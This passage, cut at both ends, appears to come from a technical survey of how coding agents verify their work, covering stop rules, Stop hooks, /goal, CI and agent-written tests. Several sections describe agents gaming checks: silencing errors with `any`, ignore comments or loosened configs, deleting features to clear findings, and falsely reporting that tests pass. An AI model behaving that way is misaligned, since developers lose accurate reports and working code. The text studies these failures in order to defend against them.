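| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2.1 | 10% | 0% |

GPT-5 ran the compiler nearly as often as Sonnet 4.6 but skipped the demo in almost half its trials. Gemini 2.5 Flash never ran the demo. It ran the compiler about twice per trial with a 10% pass rate, so most of its trials probably ended without a successful compile.

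Running the compiler more often didn't guarantee a better result. Haiku 4.5 averaged 8.6 compiler runs, partly because fixing one type error often introduced another. It used more tokens than Sonnet 4.6 (735,000 versus 640,000 per trial), and a model judge gave its code a lower score.

Canedo treats the demo rate as a sign of a model's capability, but the rate corresponds to the vendor at least as well. Both Anthropic models ran the demo most often, followed by both OpenAI models and then both Google models. GPT-5 ran it less often than Haiku 4.5 did, even though GPT-5's code scored higher. Differences in how the companies train their models may therefore partly explain the rates. The study covered only one system, with 15 trials per model, which isn't enough to settle this.

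The server's components communicate by publishing named events. If one component publishes `task.assigned` while another listens for `task.assign`, and the names are ordinary strings, the code compiles but no notification arrives. Finding the bug requires running the server and checking the notifications, because nothing crashes.

Data from outside the program causes a different kind of failure:

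```typescript
const task: Task = JSON.parse(body);
console.log(task.title.toUpperCase());
```

TypeScript code that assigns the result of `JSON.parse` to a variable of type `Task` compiles even if `Task` requires a title, but it can crash when a request arrives without one. The compiler accepts the assignment because `JSON.parse` returns a value of type `any`, which turns off type checking for that value. TypeScript removes its types before the program runs, so nothing compares the incoming data with the declaration.

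### Silencing a check

Static checks are sometimes wrong, so tools let developers turn them off. In Python, the comment `# noqa` makes many linters skip a line, and `# type: ignore` does the same for type checkers. TypeScript has `// @ts-ignore`. Developers can also disable a lint rule for the whole project or loosen a compiler setting. An agent can use any of these to get a clean result without fixing the code.

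An agent can also suppress type errors with the `any` type. If it changes a function's declaration to `pageCount(items: any, perPage: any)`, the call `pageCount("twenty", null)` passes the type check.

*Mid-Harness* (2026) includes an example of loosened configuration. A test suite failed with a TypeScript error about an import, and the agent wasn't allowed to edit the test files. One proposed step added the error's code to an ignore list in the test configuration. Another relied on a nonexistent setting to suppress the error. A verifier model scored the first step 9 and the second 3, because only the first would work. Suppressing the error may have been reasonable given the restriction on editing tests, but an ignore list can also hide the same error in other files.

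The best comparison with human authors is *Mining Type Constructs Using Patterns in AI-Generated Code* (Lee, Ul Hassan and Hindle, 2026), which examined 545 pull requests by agents and 269 by people, all involving TypeScript types. The agents added the `any` type an average of 2.16 times per pull request, compared with 0.24 for people. They also used more assertions that override the type checker. Cursor added about 2.5 `any`s for each one it removed, while GitHub Copilot removed more than it added.

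The ninefold gap probably overstates the difference in habits between agents and people. The counts are per pull request, not per line, and the agents' changes may have contained more typed code, since they also used more kinds of advanced type features (5.5 to 6.7 on average, against 2.7 for people). An agent that added `any` also wasn't necessarily silencing an error, because it may have written the type that way from the start.

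Reviewers accepted 45.8% of the agents' pull requests and 25.3% of the human ones. Lee and colleagues take this as a sign that reviewers may be missing type problems. The comparison is weak, because reviewers rejected only 2.6% of the human pull requests and left most of them undecided.

Comparable counts of how often agents add ignore comments, disable rules or loosen settings are hard to find. Agents also do a lot of genuine cleanup, and *On the Use of Agentic Coding* (2025) lists resolving linter warnings among the routine tasks developers give them.

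An agent can also clear a finding by deleting the code that caused it. Wynter's commercial checker normally warned the agent if it had removed a file the pull request added. With that warning turned off, the number of runs in which the agent removed the feature rose from 7 to 19 of 125 for Haiku 4.5, from 2 to 29 for Sonnet 5.5, and from 0 to 17 for Fable 5.1. The findings didn't create this behavior, since Fable 5.1 removed the feature in 44 of 125 runs when it worked alone, with no findings to clear.

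Developers can make checks harder to silence by keeping the configuration files read-only, as Wynter did with the projects' rule files. Some linters can also forbid the `any` type or require a written reason for each ignore comment. Suppressions are easier to find than most false passes because they leave recognisable text in the patch, so a short script can count the new ones and send them to a reviewer.

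## What decides that the work is finished

An agent can deliver a broken patch to a project with thorough tests and a strict type checker if it stops without running them. The rule for when the agent stops is separate from these checks, so a developer can change it without changing them.

Suppose a project keeps its authentication tests in five files under `tests/auth`. An agent changes how the server issues login tokens, runs `test_login.py` and `test_tokens.py`, sees 14 tests pass, and reports that the authentication tests pass. But the change has broken password resets, and the agent never ran `test_password_reset.py`, which contains a test that would fail. The false report may be careless rather than dishonest. Whether the mistake reaches the user depends on whether the stop rule relies on the agent's report, the record of its commands, or a new run of the tests.

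### The agent's own judgement

By default, Codex and Claude Code both stop when the model decides the work is done. This rule requires nothing extra, and the model has every command and every line of output available when it decides. But the agent's mistakes also carry over into the decision. In the example, the same model that treats two files as enough also decides to stop, so the false report goes straight to the user.

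The agent may also stop without running anything, much as GPT-5 often skipped the demo in Canedo's trials.

The simplest remedy is an instruction, such as the line Anthropic suggests for CLAUDE.md, which tells Claude to run the tests before reporting a task complete and to show the output. This adds about one test run per task. A user who reads the output will see that it lists two files instead of five.

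The agent still decides what counts as "the tests" and whether it has complied. It could also paste output from before its last edit. An instruction that names one command, such as `make test`, gives the agent less freedom to run only a subset of the tests.

### Goals in Claude Code and Codex

Claude Code and Codex both have a `/goal` command that lets the user write a condition for finishing. If the condition doesn't hold when the agent ends a turn (all the work between a prompt and the agent's next final message), the scaffold can start another turn without waiting for the user. The two products differ in what decides whether the condition holds.

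In Claude Code, a separate model decides whether the work is finished. After each turn, the scaffold sends the completion condition and the conversation so far to a small, fast model, which returns a verdict of met, not yet met, or impossible to satisfy, with a short reason. If the verdict is "not yet met", Claude starts another turn with the reason as guidance. Osmani's *Practical Loop Engineering* quotes a write-up explaining that this keeps Claude from ending the loop early, because Claude no longer decides what is "good enough".

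This evaluator can't run commands or read files, so it judges only what appears in the conversation. Anthropic says the condition "All tests in `test/auth` pass" works because Claude runs the tests and the evaluator can read the result. But in the example, the conversation shows a successful run of two files. The evaluator can tell that three are missing from the run only if something else in the conversation, such as a directory listing, reveals them. The condition "`pytest tests/auth` exits 0" would be safer, because the evaluator could compare the required command with the one Claude ran.

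Anthropic describes the evaluator's cost as typically negligible. The extra turns that its verdicts trigger cost more. Claude Code postpones the verdict while a background command is running, so a slow test suite can finish before the evaluator checks the conversation.

OpenAI's *Using Goals in Codex* says that the working model marks the goal complete after comparing it with evidence such as test results, changed files and benchmark output. The scaffold prompts the model to make this comparison, and Codex's documentation describes no separate judge. Willison's *Codex CLI 0.128.0 adds /goal* (2026) observes that the feature consists mainly of prompts that Codex injects at the end of a turn. Shi's *Codex Source Dive (II)* emphasizes the surrounding code more, which allows another turn only if the goal is active, the budget isn't spent and no user message is waiting.

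In the example, comparing "all authentication tests" with the commands it ran might help the model notice the three missing files, but it would make that comparison with the same context that led it to run only two. OpenAI's *Follow a goal* states that Codex stops when it is "confident it has reached the stopping condition", so this rule is closer to an instruction than to an independent check. Neither company's documentation gives an error rate for these verdicts.

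With either product, much depends on how the user writes the goal. OpenAI recommends specifying the outcome, the evidence that proves it, what must not get worse, which files and tools the agent may use, how it should choose its next attempt, and when it should give up. A goal for the example might read:

```
/goal `pytest tests/auth` exits 0 after the last code edit, its output
lists all five test files, and `git diff` shows no change under tests/.
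If one failure survives three different repairs, stop and report it.
```

Trail of Bits' *How we use /goal to find bugs in Patch the Planet* (2026) warns that an agent can satisfy any outcome in ways the user didn't intend. The company, which uses Codex goals to audit code, asks Codex to look for lazy ways to meet its own draft goal and rule them out before the run starts. Its engineers also noticed that Codex tended to skip parts of a codebase even when asked to read everything, so they built a tool called aicov that tracks which lines it has read. A similar record of which test files ran would show the gap in the authentication example, whatever the agent reported.

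### A reviewer with a fresh context

A developer can also hand the final check to another agent, which Anthropic calls a verifier subagent. It starts with an empty context window once the main session's work appears to be done, so that the assumptions behind the code don't influence the verdict.

Claude Code can run such a reviewer automatically whenever Claude tries to stop. The reviewer can read files, search the code and use other tools for up to 50 turns. The default time limit is 60 seconds, which is too short for many test suites, but the developer can raise it. Anthropic labels this feature experimental and prefers scripts for production work.

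If the reviewer in the example gets the original task and access to the repository, it can list `tests/auth`, find five files and run them all. If it gets only the main agent's summary, it may well confirm that two files pass and approve. The developer therefore has to decide carefully what to pass on. Keeping the reviewer from editing files also makes sense, because it might otherwise fix a problem itself, and no one would have reviewed the fix.

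Having another agent review the work takes more tokens and time, but the reviewer can notice problems that no test covers, such as a requirement the patch ignores. The reviewer is also a model, so it can pick the wrong command or misread the output.

### A script that blocks stopping

A Stop hook runs each time the agent finishes responding. If the hook objects, the agent has to continue. This one runs the whole authentication suite:

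```bash
#!/bin/bash
if ! output=$(pytest tests/auth 2>&1); then
    echo "$output" | tail -n 40 >&2
    exit 2
fi
```

In the example, the script runs all five files and finds the failing password-reset test. It then sends the last 40 lines of output back to the agent as the reason to continue, regardless of what the agent reported.

The `exit 2` is essential because Claude Code normally treats an exit code of 1 from a Stop hook as a fault in the hook, shows a notice and lets Claude stop. Pytest returns 1 when a test fails, so if a developer registers plain `pytest tests/auth` as the hook, the tests run but Claude can stop even when some fail.

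The same script should work in Codex, where exit code 2 also blocks. According to OpenAI's *Hooks*, the scaffold turns the hook's reason into a new user prompt. Claude Code also runs hooks that get a verdict from a model or an agent, but Codex skips these and runs only command hooks for now.

The main drawback is the added time, since the hook runs after every response, even an answer to a simple question. With a four-minute test suite, 15 responses add an hour. The script can avoid much of this by skipping the tests if no file has changed since they last passed. Claude Code also has a narrower hook, TaskCompleted, which runs when an agent marks an item on its task list as complete. It runs less often, but if an agent working alone never marks the item complete, the hook doesn't run.

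A script misses whatever its command doesn't test. If the developer had listed only the two files in the hook, the patch would have passed. The agent may also be able to edit the script or the settings that register it, so both should be read-only during the task. Companies can put hooks in centrally managed settings, where a project's own settings can't switch them off.

### Continuous integration and human review

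Continuous integration (CI) is an automated build that runs a project's checks on a separate machine when someone proposes a change. Many projects don't allow a merge until the checks pass. CI can therefore keep an unfinished patch out of the main code, but it doesn't control when the agent stops.

CI tests the repository as the patch leaves it, regardless of what the agent reported. In the example, it runs all five authentication files along with the rest of the suite, so it can also catch damage in other parts of the program. The result arrives minutes later, often after the agent's session has ended, so someone has to send the agent back to work if a test fails. Anthropic suggests tracking how often agent-written changes pass CI on the first attempt. A low rate would suggest that the earlier stop rules let too many faulty changes through, or that the agent's environment differs from the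 CI machine's.

A human reviewer sees the changed lines, the agent's description and the CI results. In Anthropic's recommended workflow, the code's owner approves the change and can concentrate on its purpose and risks, because the test evidence is already attached. The reviewer may also know about things the user wanted that no one wrote down, and no script can check for those.

Human review usually takes more time and effort than any other check. If the earlier rules are weak, the reviewer has to examine everything and becomes the bottleneck. Reviewers also rely on the evidence they are shown. Suppose the project's CI skips the password-reset tests because they need a mail server. The reviewer then sees a green mark next to a claim that the authentication tests pass, and can discover that some were skipped only by opening the log and counting files.

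### Loops that make no progress

A rule that keeps sending the agent back to work also needs a way to end the run when the agent isn't succeeding. The user can always interrupt, but an unattended run depends on automatic limits.

| Mechanism | What ends the loop without success |
|---|---|
| Claude Code `/goal` | A verdict of "impossible", several turns in a row without a tool call, or a limit written into the condition |
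| Codex `/goal` | A "blocked" status, a spent token budget, or a continuation turn without a tool call |
| Claude Code Stop hook | Eight blocks in a row with no tool call in between |
| Codex Stop hook | No documented cap, so the script has to let the agent stop |
| Aider's automatic tests | A fixed number of repair rounds |

Several of these limits detect inactivity rather than lack of progress. Anthropic notes that the count toward the limit of eight resets whenever Claude calls a tool. An agent that made the same wrong edit and reran the same test 50 times would never reach the limit. Codex's first Stop hooks could not block twice in a row, but a later change, *[hooks] stop continuation & stop_hook_active mechanics*, deliberately allowed them to loop forever.

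The user has to limit attempts, turns or tokens to catch repeated failed repairs. *Codex CLI /goal Workflows* (Vaughan, 2026) includes a migration goal with an instruction to stop if Codex can't fix a failing test within three attempts. The model has to count its own attempts, so this limit is only as reliable as any other instruction. OpenAI also suggests that after each attempt the agent record what it changed, the benchmark result and what it will try next. This log makes repeated repairs easier to spot, especially after the scaffold has replaced the earlier conversation with a summary.

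The right limit on attempts depends on the task. Three may be enough to fix a one-line bug but far too few for tuning performance, where most experiments fail.

Reaching a limit shouldn't count as success. When a Codex goal runs out of budget, the model should stop substantive work, summarise its progress and blockers, and name the next useful step. In Shi's example, an agent has to cut a page's response time from 180 milliseconds to below 120, but has only reached 130 when the budget runs out. Codex records that goal as budget-limited, not complete.

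Claude Code is less clear on this point. The user sets a limit by adding a clause such as "or stop after 20 turns" to the condition. Reaching turn 20 presumably satisfies the condition, in which case Claude Code would record the goal as achieved even if the tests still fail. A user who sets such a limit should read the evaluator's reason as well as the status.

### A check that cannot pass

Suppose the agent has fixed password resets, but the test needs a mail server and the sandbox blocks network access. The Stop hook fails every time, and no correct edit to the code will make it pass. The agent can keep trying until it hits a limit, or it can get past the hook by changing the test or special-casing the code. A stop rule that accepts only success therefore gives the agent a reason to game the check.

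Codex's goal feature originally had a version of this problem. *Codex /goal Implementation* (patleeman, 2026) describes the April 2026 code, in which the model could change an existing goal's status only to "complete". A post on the developer site CSDN reproduces later code that adds "blocked". The model may set this status only after the same obstacle has persisted for at least three consecutive turns and the model can't make meaningful progress without the user or some outside change. If the user resumes the goal, the count starts again.

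In Claude Code, the goal evaluator can return "impossible", which clears the goal and records it as failed, with the reason. A Stop hook that asks a model for a verdict can do the same, but one that starts a reviewing agent can't. Anthropic advises that hook scripts let Claude stop if the `stop_hook_active` field is true, which means a Stop hook has already made Claude continue. This prevents an endless loop, but the hook can then make Claude continue only once, so after one failed run the agent can stop with the tests still failing.

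A better script would keep its own record of test failures. It could ignore tests that were failing before the task, keep blocking while the set of failures is changing, and let the agent stop after the same failure has appeared, say, three times. It should then report the failure, because Claude Code normally shows the user nothing when a hook lets the agent stop. Both scaffolds let a hook return a warning message for this purpose.

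In general, the agent should be able to end its session without anyone treating the work as finished. Its final report should name the failing check, show why the code isn't the cause, and ask for whatever is missing, in this case access to a mail server. The patch should stay unmerged until the test has run in an environment where it can pass or a person decides to accept the patch without that run.

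An agent that can give up too easily may abandon work that is merely difficult. Codex's three-turn rule guards against this, but it uses extra turns when the obstacle is obvious from the start. Claude Code's evaluator can end the attempt sooner, but it can't test whether the mail server is unreachable. It should therefore have the output of a failed connection, not just the agent's statement that the task can't be done.

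## Tests that the agent writes for itself

The stop rules in the previous section work only if some test can fail when the patch is wrong. The repository often has no such test for a newly reported bug, since the developers would probably have noticed the failure already. The agent can either submit its patch without evidence that the bug is gone or write its own test.

### Why agents write tests

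In the page-count example, the developer added a test for the missing page before the agent started. If the developer had only forwarded the customers' complaint, the agent would have had just the shop's other eleven tests, which all pass on the buggy code and so can't show whether the bug is fixed. To check its fix, the agent would have to call the function with 25 products and compare the result with the value it believes is right. On every SWE-bench task, the agent likewise starts without a test for the reported bug.

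A useful test for a bug fix fails on the old code and passes on a correct fix, like a FAIL_TO_PASS test on SWE-bench. `assert page_count(25, 10) == 3` does both. `assert isinstance(page_count(25, 10), int)` also passes on the old code, so a pass shows only that the function still returns a whole number. The agent has the old code, so it can easily confirm that a test fails there. Since nobody has written a correct fix yet, the agent has to work out the expected value from the issue and the repository, and it may get this value wrong.

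### One misunderstanding in both the patch and the test

*EXECCRITIC* (Tao, Peng and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a function that fails only when it receives an empty list. An agent overlooks this condition, fixes the ordinary case, and writes a test that uses a non-empty list. The test passes and the agent concludes that it has resolved the issue, although the bug remains. Asking the same agent for more tests may not help, because the same oversight can affect those tests too.

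Something close to this happened on a task from Django, a Python web framework. The code had to raise an error if an argument called `real_apps` had the wrong type. The agent's first patch made the check conditional:

```python
if real_apps:               # first patch: an empty list skips the check
if real_apps is not None:   # second patch: the check covers an empty list
```

The first version accepted an empty list because Python treats an empty list as false. A separate agent wrote a test that passed in an empty list and checked for an error, but the code raised none. The first agent then changed the condition.

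An agent's fix and its tests can also share a mistake about where the problem lies. Mehtiyev and Assunção (2026), in *Beyond Resolution Rates*, analysed 9,374 runs by 19 agents on SWE-bench Verified and found 12 tasks that no agent solved, even though the human fix changed at most ten lines of one file. In one, the plotting library Matplotlib doubles a figure's resolution setting on some high-resolution screens. Saving the figure stored the doubled value, so each save and reload doubled it again. The human fix is three lines in the code that saves the figure. The best agent tried to prevent the initial doubling by editing four files of display code. Mehtiyev and Assunção report that the best agents' fixes on these 12 tasks compiled and passed the agents' own tests.

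*VerifierBench* (2026) calls a related pattern "confirmatory self-testing". In that benchmark, models write programs that judge other agents' solutions, then test those programs. Some of the programs rejected valid solutions that edited an unexpected file. The models' tests missed this error because every valid solution in them edited a file that the program already allowed, and more tests of the same kind would have missed it too.

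Newer agents still miss their own errors. *FeatureArc* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested ten agents, including ones built on Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. Each agent extended a feature through two to ten successive requests, or stages, without outside feedback. In 94.9% of the stages that followed a failed stage, the agent never noticed the earlier error. The agents' own tests rarely rechecked earlier stages.

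### How much a passing self-written test is worth

Xu and Wu (2026), in *Validation Evidence in LLM Repair Agents*, measured how often a passing check could have detected the bug. They recorded the checks that GPT-5.6 ran after its first edit on 110 bug-fixing tasks, including both existing tests and new ones, and reran each check on the original buggy code and on the developers' fix. Of the 2,548 passes they could compare, 46.0% also passed on the buggy code. Many of these were still useful for catching damage to older behaviour, and most runs contained at least one check that detected the bug. But 23.8% of ordinary runs ended with a submitted patch and no passing check that could distinguish the patch from the original code.

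A check that fails on the buggy code can still be too strict. Among the checks that failed on the buggy code and passed on the agent's patch, 26.9% also failed on the developers' own fix. These checks depended on details of the agent's solution, such as a particular error message, so they would fail on a correct patch that worked differently.

*Done, But Still Working* (2026) reports that, with mini-SWE-agent, 25% to 34% of the runs that passed a self-test did so on a patch that failed the hidden tests. Choosing the right test file helped only somewhat, since 28% of the patches that passed were still wrong when agents using Qwen3.6-27B ran the module or file that holds the hidden tests. Only 2% to 6% of runs later reached a correct patch after a false pass, so letting the agent continue would seldom have helped. This fits the idea that the patch and the test share a mistake, since an agent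 that misread the issue has no new information to correct its reading.

*TDD-Agent* (2026) describes an agent that revises its tests and code together. Most of the agent's failed solutions still passed its own tests. In fewer than 10% of the failures, the agent broke correct code to satisfy a wrong test or discarded a valid test to accommodate wrong code.

### Writing more tests or fewer

*Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) examined whether agents do better with self-written tests than without them. It studied 5,000 runs on SWE-bench Verified, all with mini-SWE-agent, which gives the model a shell and little else. The first 3,000 were public runs of six models on all 500 tasks. The standard prompt recommended testing edge cases and left the model to decide how.

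Models that wrote new test files more often did not always resolve more tasks. GPT-5.2 wrote them in 2.4% of tasks and resolved 71.8%, while Kimi K2 Thinking wrote them in 97.6% and resolved 63.4%. Claude Opus 4.5 had the highest resolved rate, 74.4%, and wrote them in 83.6% of tasks. These models differ in many other ways, so the comparison can't show how writing more or fewer tests would change a given model's resolved rate.

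GPT-5.2 may still have checked its work in other ways. Chen and colleagues counted Python files with names such as `test_pages.py`. Without creating one, GPT-5.2 could have run the project's existing tests or typed a few lines of Python into the shell. The 2.4% therefore measures how often it wrote such files, and is little evidence of how often it ran its code.

Many of the new files weren't tests in the strict sense. In all five models that wrote enough of them to analyse, statements that print values outnumbered assertions. On the tasks it solved, Claude Opus 4.5 wrote an average of 20 such prints and 5 assertions. The difference matters for stop rules that read only the exit code:

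```python
print(page_count(25, 10))        # exits with 0 whatever the value
assert page_count(25, 10) == 3   # exits with 1 if the value is wrong
```

Most of these prints showed a function's result, an intermediate value or a field of an object, which can help the agent understand unfamiliar code. But the model has to decide whether the printed value is right, and it may accept a wrong value if it has misread the issue.

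For the remaining 2,000 runs, Chen and colleagues changed the prompt. They asked two models to write at least one new test file and told two others not to write any new test files or scripts.

| Model | Instruction | Tasks where the model switched as asked | Tasks resolved, of 500 | Input tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | Write tests | 93.2% | 359 → 359 | +9.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Write tests | 36.8% | 371 → 366 | −3.7% |
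| Kimi K2 Thinking | Don't write tests | 68.0% | 317 → 304 | −49.0% |
| DeepSeek v3.2 Reasoner | Don't write tests | 74.6% | 300 → 291 | −32.9% |

None of the changes in the number of resolved tasks is statistically significant. The clearest case is GPT-5.2, which went from almost never writing test files to nearly always writing them, yet resolved the same number of tasks. Its outcome changed on 54 tasks, with 27 newly solved and 27 newly failed. Running the same prompt twice would probably produce some of this turnover.

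In the other direction, both models that had to stop writing tests solved fewer tasks. For Kimi K2 Thinking, the 95% confidence interval runs from a loss of 6.4 percentage points to a gain of 1.2, so Chen and colleagues warn that the results don't establish equal effectiveness. On the 373 tasks where DeepSeek stopped writing test files, it lost 49 solved tasks and gained 28, a net loss of 21 that was partly offset by gains on other tasks. This isn't a clean comparison, because it sorts tasks by what the model did in each run, but it is a reason not to treat the lack of a significant overall difference as evidence that nothing was lost.

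The savings are much clearer. Kimi K2 Thinking used about half as many input tokens when it wrote no new test files. For a company running many cheap, low-risk tasks, that saving could be worth a loss of two or three points, if the loss is real.

### Validation across 19 agents

Across the 19 agents in Mehtiyev and Assunção's larger study, those that spent a greater share of their steps on validation tended to resolve more tasks, with a rank correlation of 0.50. The share ranged from 0.1% to 39.3%. One exception, an agent that combined the Trae scaffold with a Doubao model, resolved 78% of tasks with almost no validation.

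Every agent attempted the same 500 tasks, apart from a few failed runs, so the correlation can't come from differences in task difficulty. It may come from differences between the models. On both simple and complex tasks, strong agents spent 35% to 37% of their steps on validation, while weak agents spent 12% to 19%. Mehtiyev and Assunção found that one model did almost the same amount of validation in two scaffolds with very different prompts, 18.2 and 20.0 actions per run. Validation therefore looks like a stable habit of each model, and better models may just do more of it. Chen and colleagues compared each model with itself and found no clear benefit from one part of that habit.

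Mehtiyev and Assunção also compared successful and failed runs on the same task, but they report run length. On the 416 tasks that some agents solved and others didn't, successful runs averaged 44.0 steps and failed ones 39.6. This reverses the finding Rombaut cites, and suggests that task difficulty largely explains why failed runs are usually longer. On any one task, the agents that succeed tend to be more thorough, and some of their extra steps are presumably tests. But those agents also have better models, so the comparison doesn't show that a given agent would succeed more often if it tested longer.

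### Tests from a separate agent

In ExecCritic, a system by Tao and colleagues, a separate test agent writes the test. It reads the issue and the old code but never sees the patch. It submits a test, the exact command to run it, and a short description of the expected behaviour. The scaffold runs the test on the old code and accepts it only if it fails because of the code's behaviour rather than, for example, a missing library. The test agent has five attempts.

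The scaffold then freezes the test so that the repair agent, which writes the patch, can't weaken it. The repair agent writes a first patch, and the scaffold runs the test on it. If the patch passes, the scaffold submits it immediately. If it fails, the repair agent sees the test's output but not its source code, and has up to five rounds to revise the patch. It may also submit a patch that still fails if it judges the test to be wrong. If the test agent produces no acceptable test, the scaffold submits the first patch.

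The main experiment used one repair agent, built on the small open model Qwen-3.5-35B-A3B, and changed only the source of the tests. A test counts as valid here if it fails on the old code and passes on the human fix.

| Source of the frozen test | Valid tests | Resolved rate on SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|
| No separate test | – | 61.2% |
| The same Qwen model | 22.2% | 57.3% |
| Qwen after training to write tests | 62.2% | 64.1% |
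| GPT-5.6 | 87.8% | 65.3% |
| The benchmark's reference tests | – | 69.4% |

Compared with having no separate test, weak tests made the agent perform worse and better tests made it perform better. The runs with tests used more compute because they had extra rounds of revision. But extra attempts alone can't explain the gains, since the runs with weak tests had those rounds too.

The drop in the resolved rate with weak tests probably comes from false failures. If a wrong first patch passes the frozen test, the scaffold submits it, just as it would have with no test, so a false pass doesn't lower the resolved rate in this comparison. Apart from random variation, the rate can fall only when the test rejects a correct patch and the repair agent then breaks it. This is the reverse of the pattern in *TDD-Agent*, where the agent could change its tests. Freezing a test prevents the agent from changing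 its requirement, whether or not that requirement is correct.

A short calculation shows how the balance works. Let a be the share of first patches that are correct. The test rejects a wrong patch with probability d, and the agent then repairs it with probability r. The test rejects a correct patch with probability f, and the agent then breaks it with probability b. The resolved rate changes by

(1 − a) × d × r − a × f × b

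Suppose 61 of 100 first patches are correct. If the tests catch half of the 39 wrong patches and the agent repairs a quarter of those, it gains about 5 tasks. If the tests also reject 30% of the 61 correct patches and the agent breaks half of those, it loses about 9, for a net loss of about 4. If the tests rejected only 5% of the correct patches, the agent would instead have a net gain of about 3. These probabilities are invented, but they show how results like those in the table can arise. A stronger agent also needs better tests. If 82 first patches were correct, the same improved tests would bring almost no gain, because there would be fewer wrong patches to repair and more correct ones to break.

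### GPT-5.6 on two benchmarks

Tao and colleagues also gave GPT-5.6 tests written by GPT-5.6. On SWE-bench Verified, these tests raised its resolved rate from 81.5% to 85.7%, while the reference tests raised it to 89.7%. The generated tests therefore produced about half as much improvement as the reference tests. Even a separate session of the same model can evidently provide useful information.

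On SWE-Bench Pro, generated tests raised the rate only from 61.6% to 62.3%, while reference tests raised it to 73.4%. Tao and colleagues suggest that one generated test, which concentrates on a single behaviour, covers too little of a Pro task. Pro tasks have a median of three hidden tests for the requested change and an average of 14.43, compared with one and 3.03 on Verified. The broken tasks that OpenAI found in Pro may also contribute to the gap. If a hidden test requires something that isn't in the issue, a test agent can't infer it, but feedback from the reference test reveals it.

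Even with reference tests, the Qwen repair agent failed on about 30% of Verified tasks. A correct failure message helps only if the agent can find the cause of the failure. In one successful case, from the documentation tool Sphinx, a first patch had edited the wrong parser. The test expected the text `name (dict(str, str))` and got `str) name (dict(str,)`. The repair agent used that output to find the code that split the text in the wrong place, although it took two rounds and 75 steps.

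### How often generated tests are correct

Most models are much worse at writing tests than GPT-5.6. In *REAgent*, Kuang, Tao and colleagues (2026) evaluated test scripts that DeepSeek-V3.2 and Qwen-Plus wrote for 100 tasks from each of three benchmarks. They counted a script as correct only if its test for the bug failed before the human fix and passed afterwards, and its tests of older behaviour passed both times. When the models were simply asked for tests, an average of 12.97% of their scripts were correct.

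REAgent has a model turn the issue into a detailed specification, with steps to reproduce the bug, expected behaviour and criteria for success. It then generates tests from the specification and revises both over several rounds. Kuang and colleagues report that the share of correct tests rose from 23.44% after one round to 46.41% after four, though the six results behind the 46.41% figure average closer to 44%. The improvement suggests that many bad tests come from misunderstanding the task, and that reading it more carefully can partly correct this.

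Imperfect tests were still useful in REAgent because it ran ten test scripts on each patch and used the share that passed as a score. When Kuang and colleagues replaced the tests with a model's assessment of the specification, the resolved rate fell by an average of 7.67 percentage points. A score from ten scripts is less vulnerable to one bad test than ExecCritic's single frozen test, provided the scripts don't all contain the same mistake.

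Having a different agent or tool write the tests reduces that risk but doesn't remove it. Xu and Wu cite work by Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis, who found that tests written after seeing an incorrect implementation detect fewer faults than independently written ones. But *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) reports an experiment where a separate tool generated the tests, and 50 of the 229 Claude 3.7 Sonnet patches that passed them failed the withheld tests. For GPT-4o, it was 58 of 176. These models are older, but Tao and colleagues acknowledge that two agents can still misread the same vague issue in the same way.

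### Reconciling the two experiments

Chen and colleagues found that test writing made little measurable difference, while Tao and colleagues found that tests could lower or raise the resolved rate by about four points. Chen and colleagues varied whether an agent created new test files, whereas Tao and colleagues kept the repair agent the same and varied the quality of a test. In the first experiment, the agent still chose what to test, decided whether to act on the result, and could use another kind of check in place of a test file. In the second, the agent hadn't written the test and couldn't edit it, and the test's result decided whether the agent got another round.

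Both results make sense if a test helps mainly by exposing an error that the agent would otherwise have submitted. An extra test based on the same misreading of the issue as the patch will pass and change nothing. Printing a value doesn't help either if the value is wrong but looks right to the model. A valid test based on a fresh reading of the issue is more likely to fail on a wrong patch, but it improves the result only if the agent can use the failure and such tests don't reject too many correct patches.

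In an experiment by Xu and Wu, the scaffold told some agents, after a passing check, whether that check also passed on the buggy code. Others got a general reminder that a passing check may cover only part of the issue. The share of runs that ended with only uninformative passes was 23.8% with no message, 21.4% with the reminder and 13.6% with the specific feedback. The resolved rate barely changed, at 65.9%, 66.0% and 66.8%. Learning that a test is uninformative doesn't show an agent what it has misunderstood, and many of the patches may already have been correct. The experiment also can't rule out a gain of about four points, the gain GPT-5.6 got from separate tests on Verified.

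None of these studies isolates the benefit of having a separate author write the tests. A study that did would have the same model write frozen tests both in the session that produces the patch and in a fresh session, with the same number of revision rounds. ExecCritic combines a separate author with frozen tests, a requirement that the tests fail on the old code, and extra revision, so its gain can't be attributed to any one of these.

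Running a new test on the old code is still a quick precaution. Xu and Wu's reruns on the buggy code took a median of 11 seconds per run, and an agent can do the same by writing the test before the patch. This would catch the `isinstance` test for `page_count`, which passes on the old code, but not `assert page_count(25, 10) == 4`, which fails on the old code but would push the agent towards a wrong patch. The developer can prevent that by including one expected result in the request, such as "25 products should give three pages".

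## Retrying and choosing among patches when tests are imperfect

An agent that often gets a task wrong may still get it right occasionally, so a scaffold can make several attempts and use tests to pick one. In *TEX*, Gokul, Bansal and colleagues (2026) ran four agents built on Claude Sonnet 4 on each of 433 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. A single agent's patch passed the hidden tests 57.8% of the time, but at least one of the four patches passed on 68.4% of tasks. A perfect selector would therefore have raised the pass rate by more than ten percentage points using the same patches. The tests an agent can run during a task are less reliable selectors because they pass some wrong patches and fail some correct ones.

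### Voting with tests

The simplest method keeps the first patch that passes. If several pass, the scaffold needs another way to choose, and *CodeT* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) introduced one based on agreement. A model wrote many programs and tests for each problem. CodeT ran every program on every test and grouped the programs that passed the same tests. It scored each group by multiplying the number of programs in it by the number of tests they passed, then returned a program from the top group. On HumanEval, a set of 164 short Python problems, this raised the share that an early OpenAI code model solved with one submission from 47.0% to 65.8%.

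Suppose a model writes ten versions of `page_count` and five correct tests, for 0, 7, 20, 25 and 41 products.

| Version | Programs | Tests passed | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rounds down and adds one | 6 | 3 | 18 |
| Rounds up (correct) | 3 | 5 | 15 |
| Leaves the bug in place | 1 | 2 | 2 |

The wrong version wins because the model makes that mistake so often. If four programs contained the mistake instead of six, the wrong version would score 12 and the correct version would win. Liang and colleagues warn more generally that candidates may agree because they reflect the same misconception.

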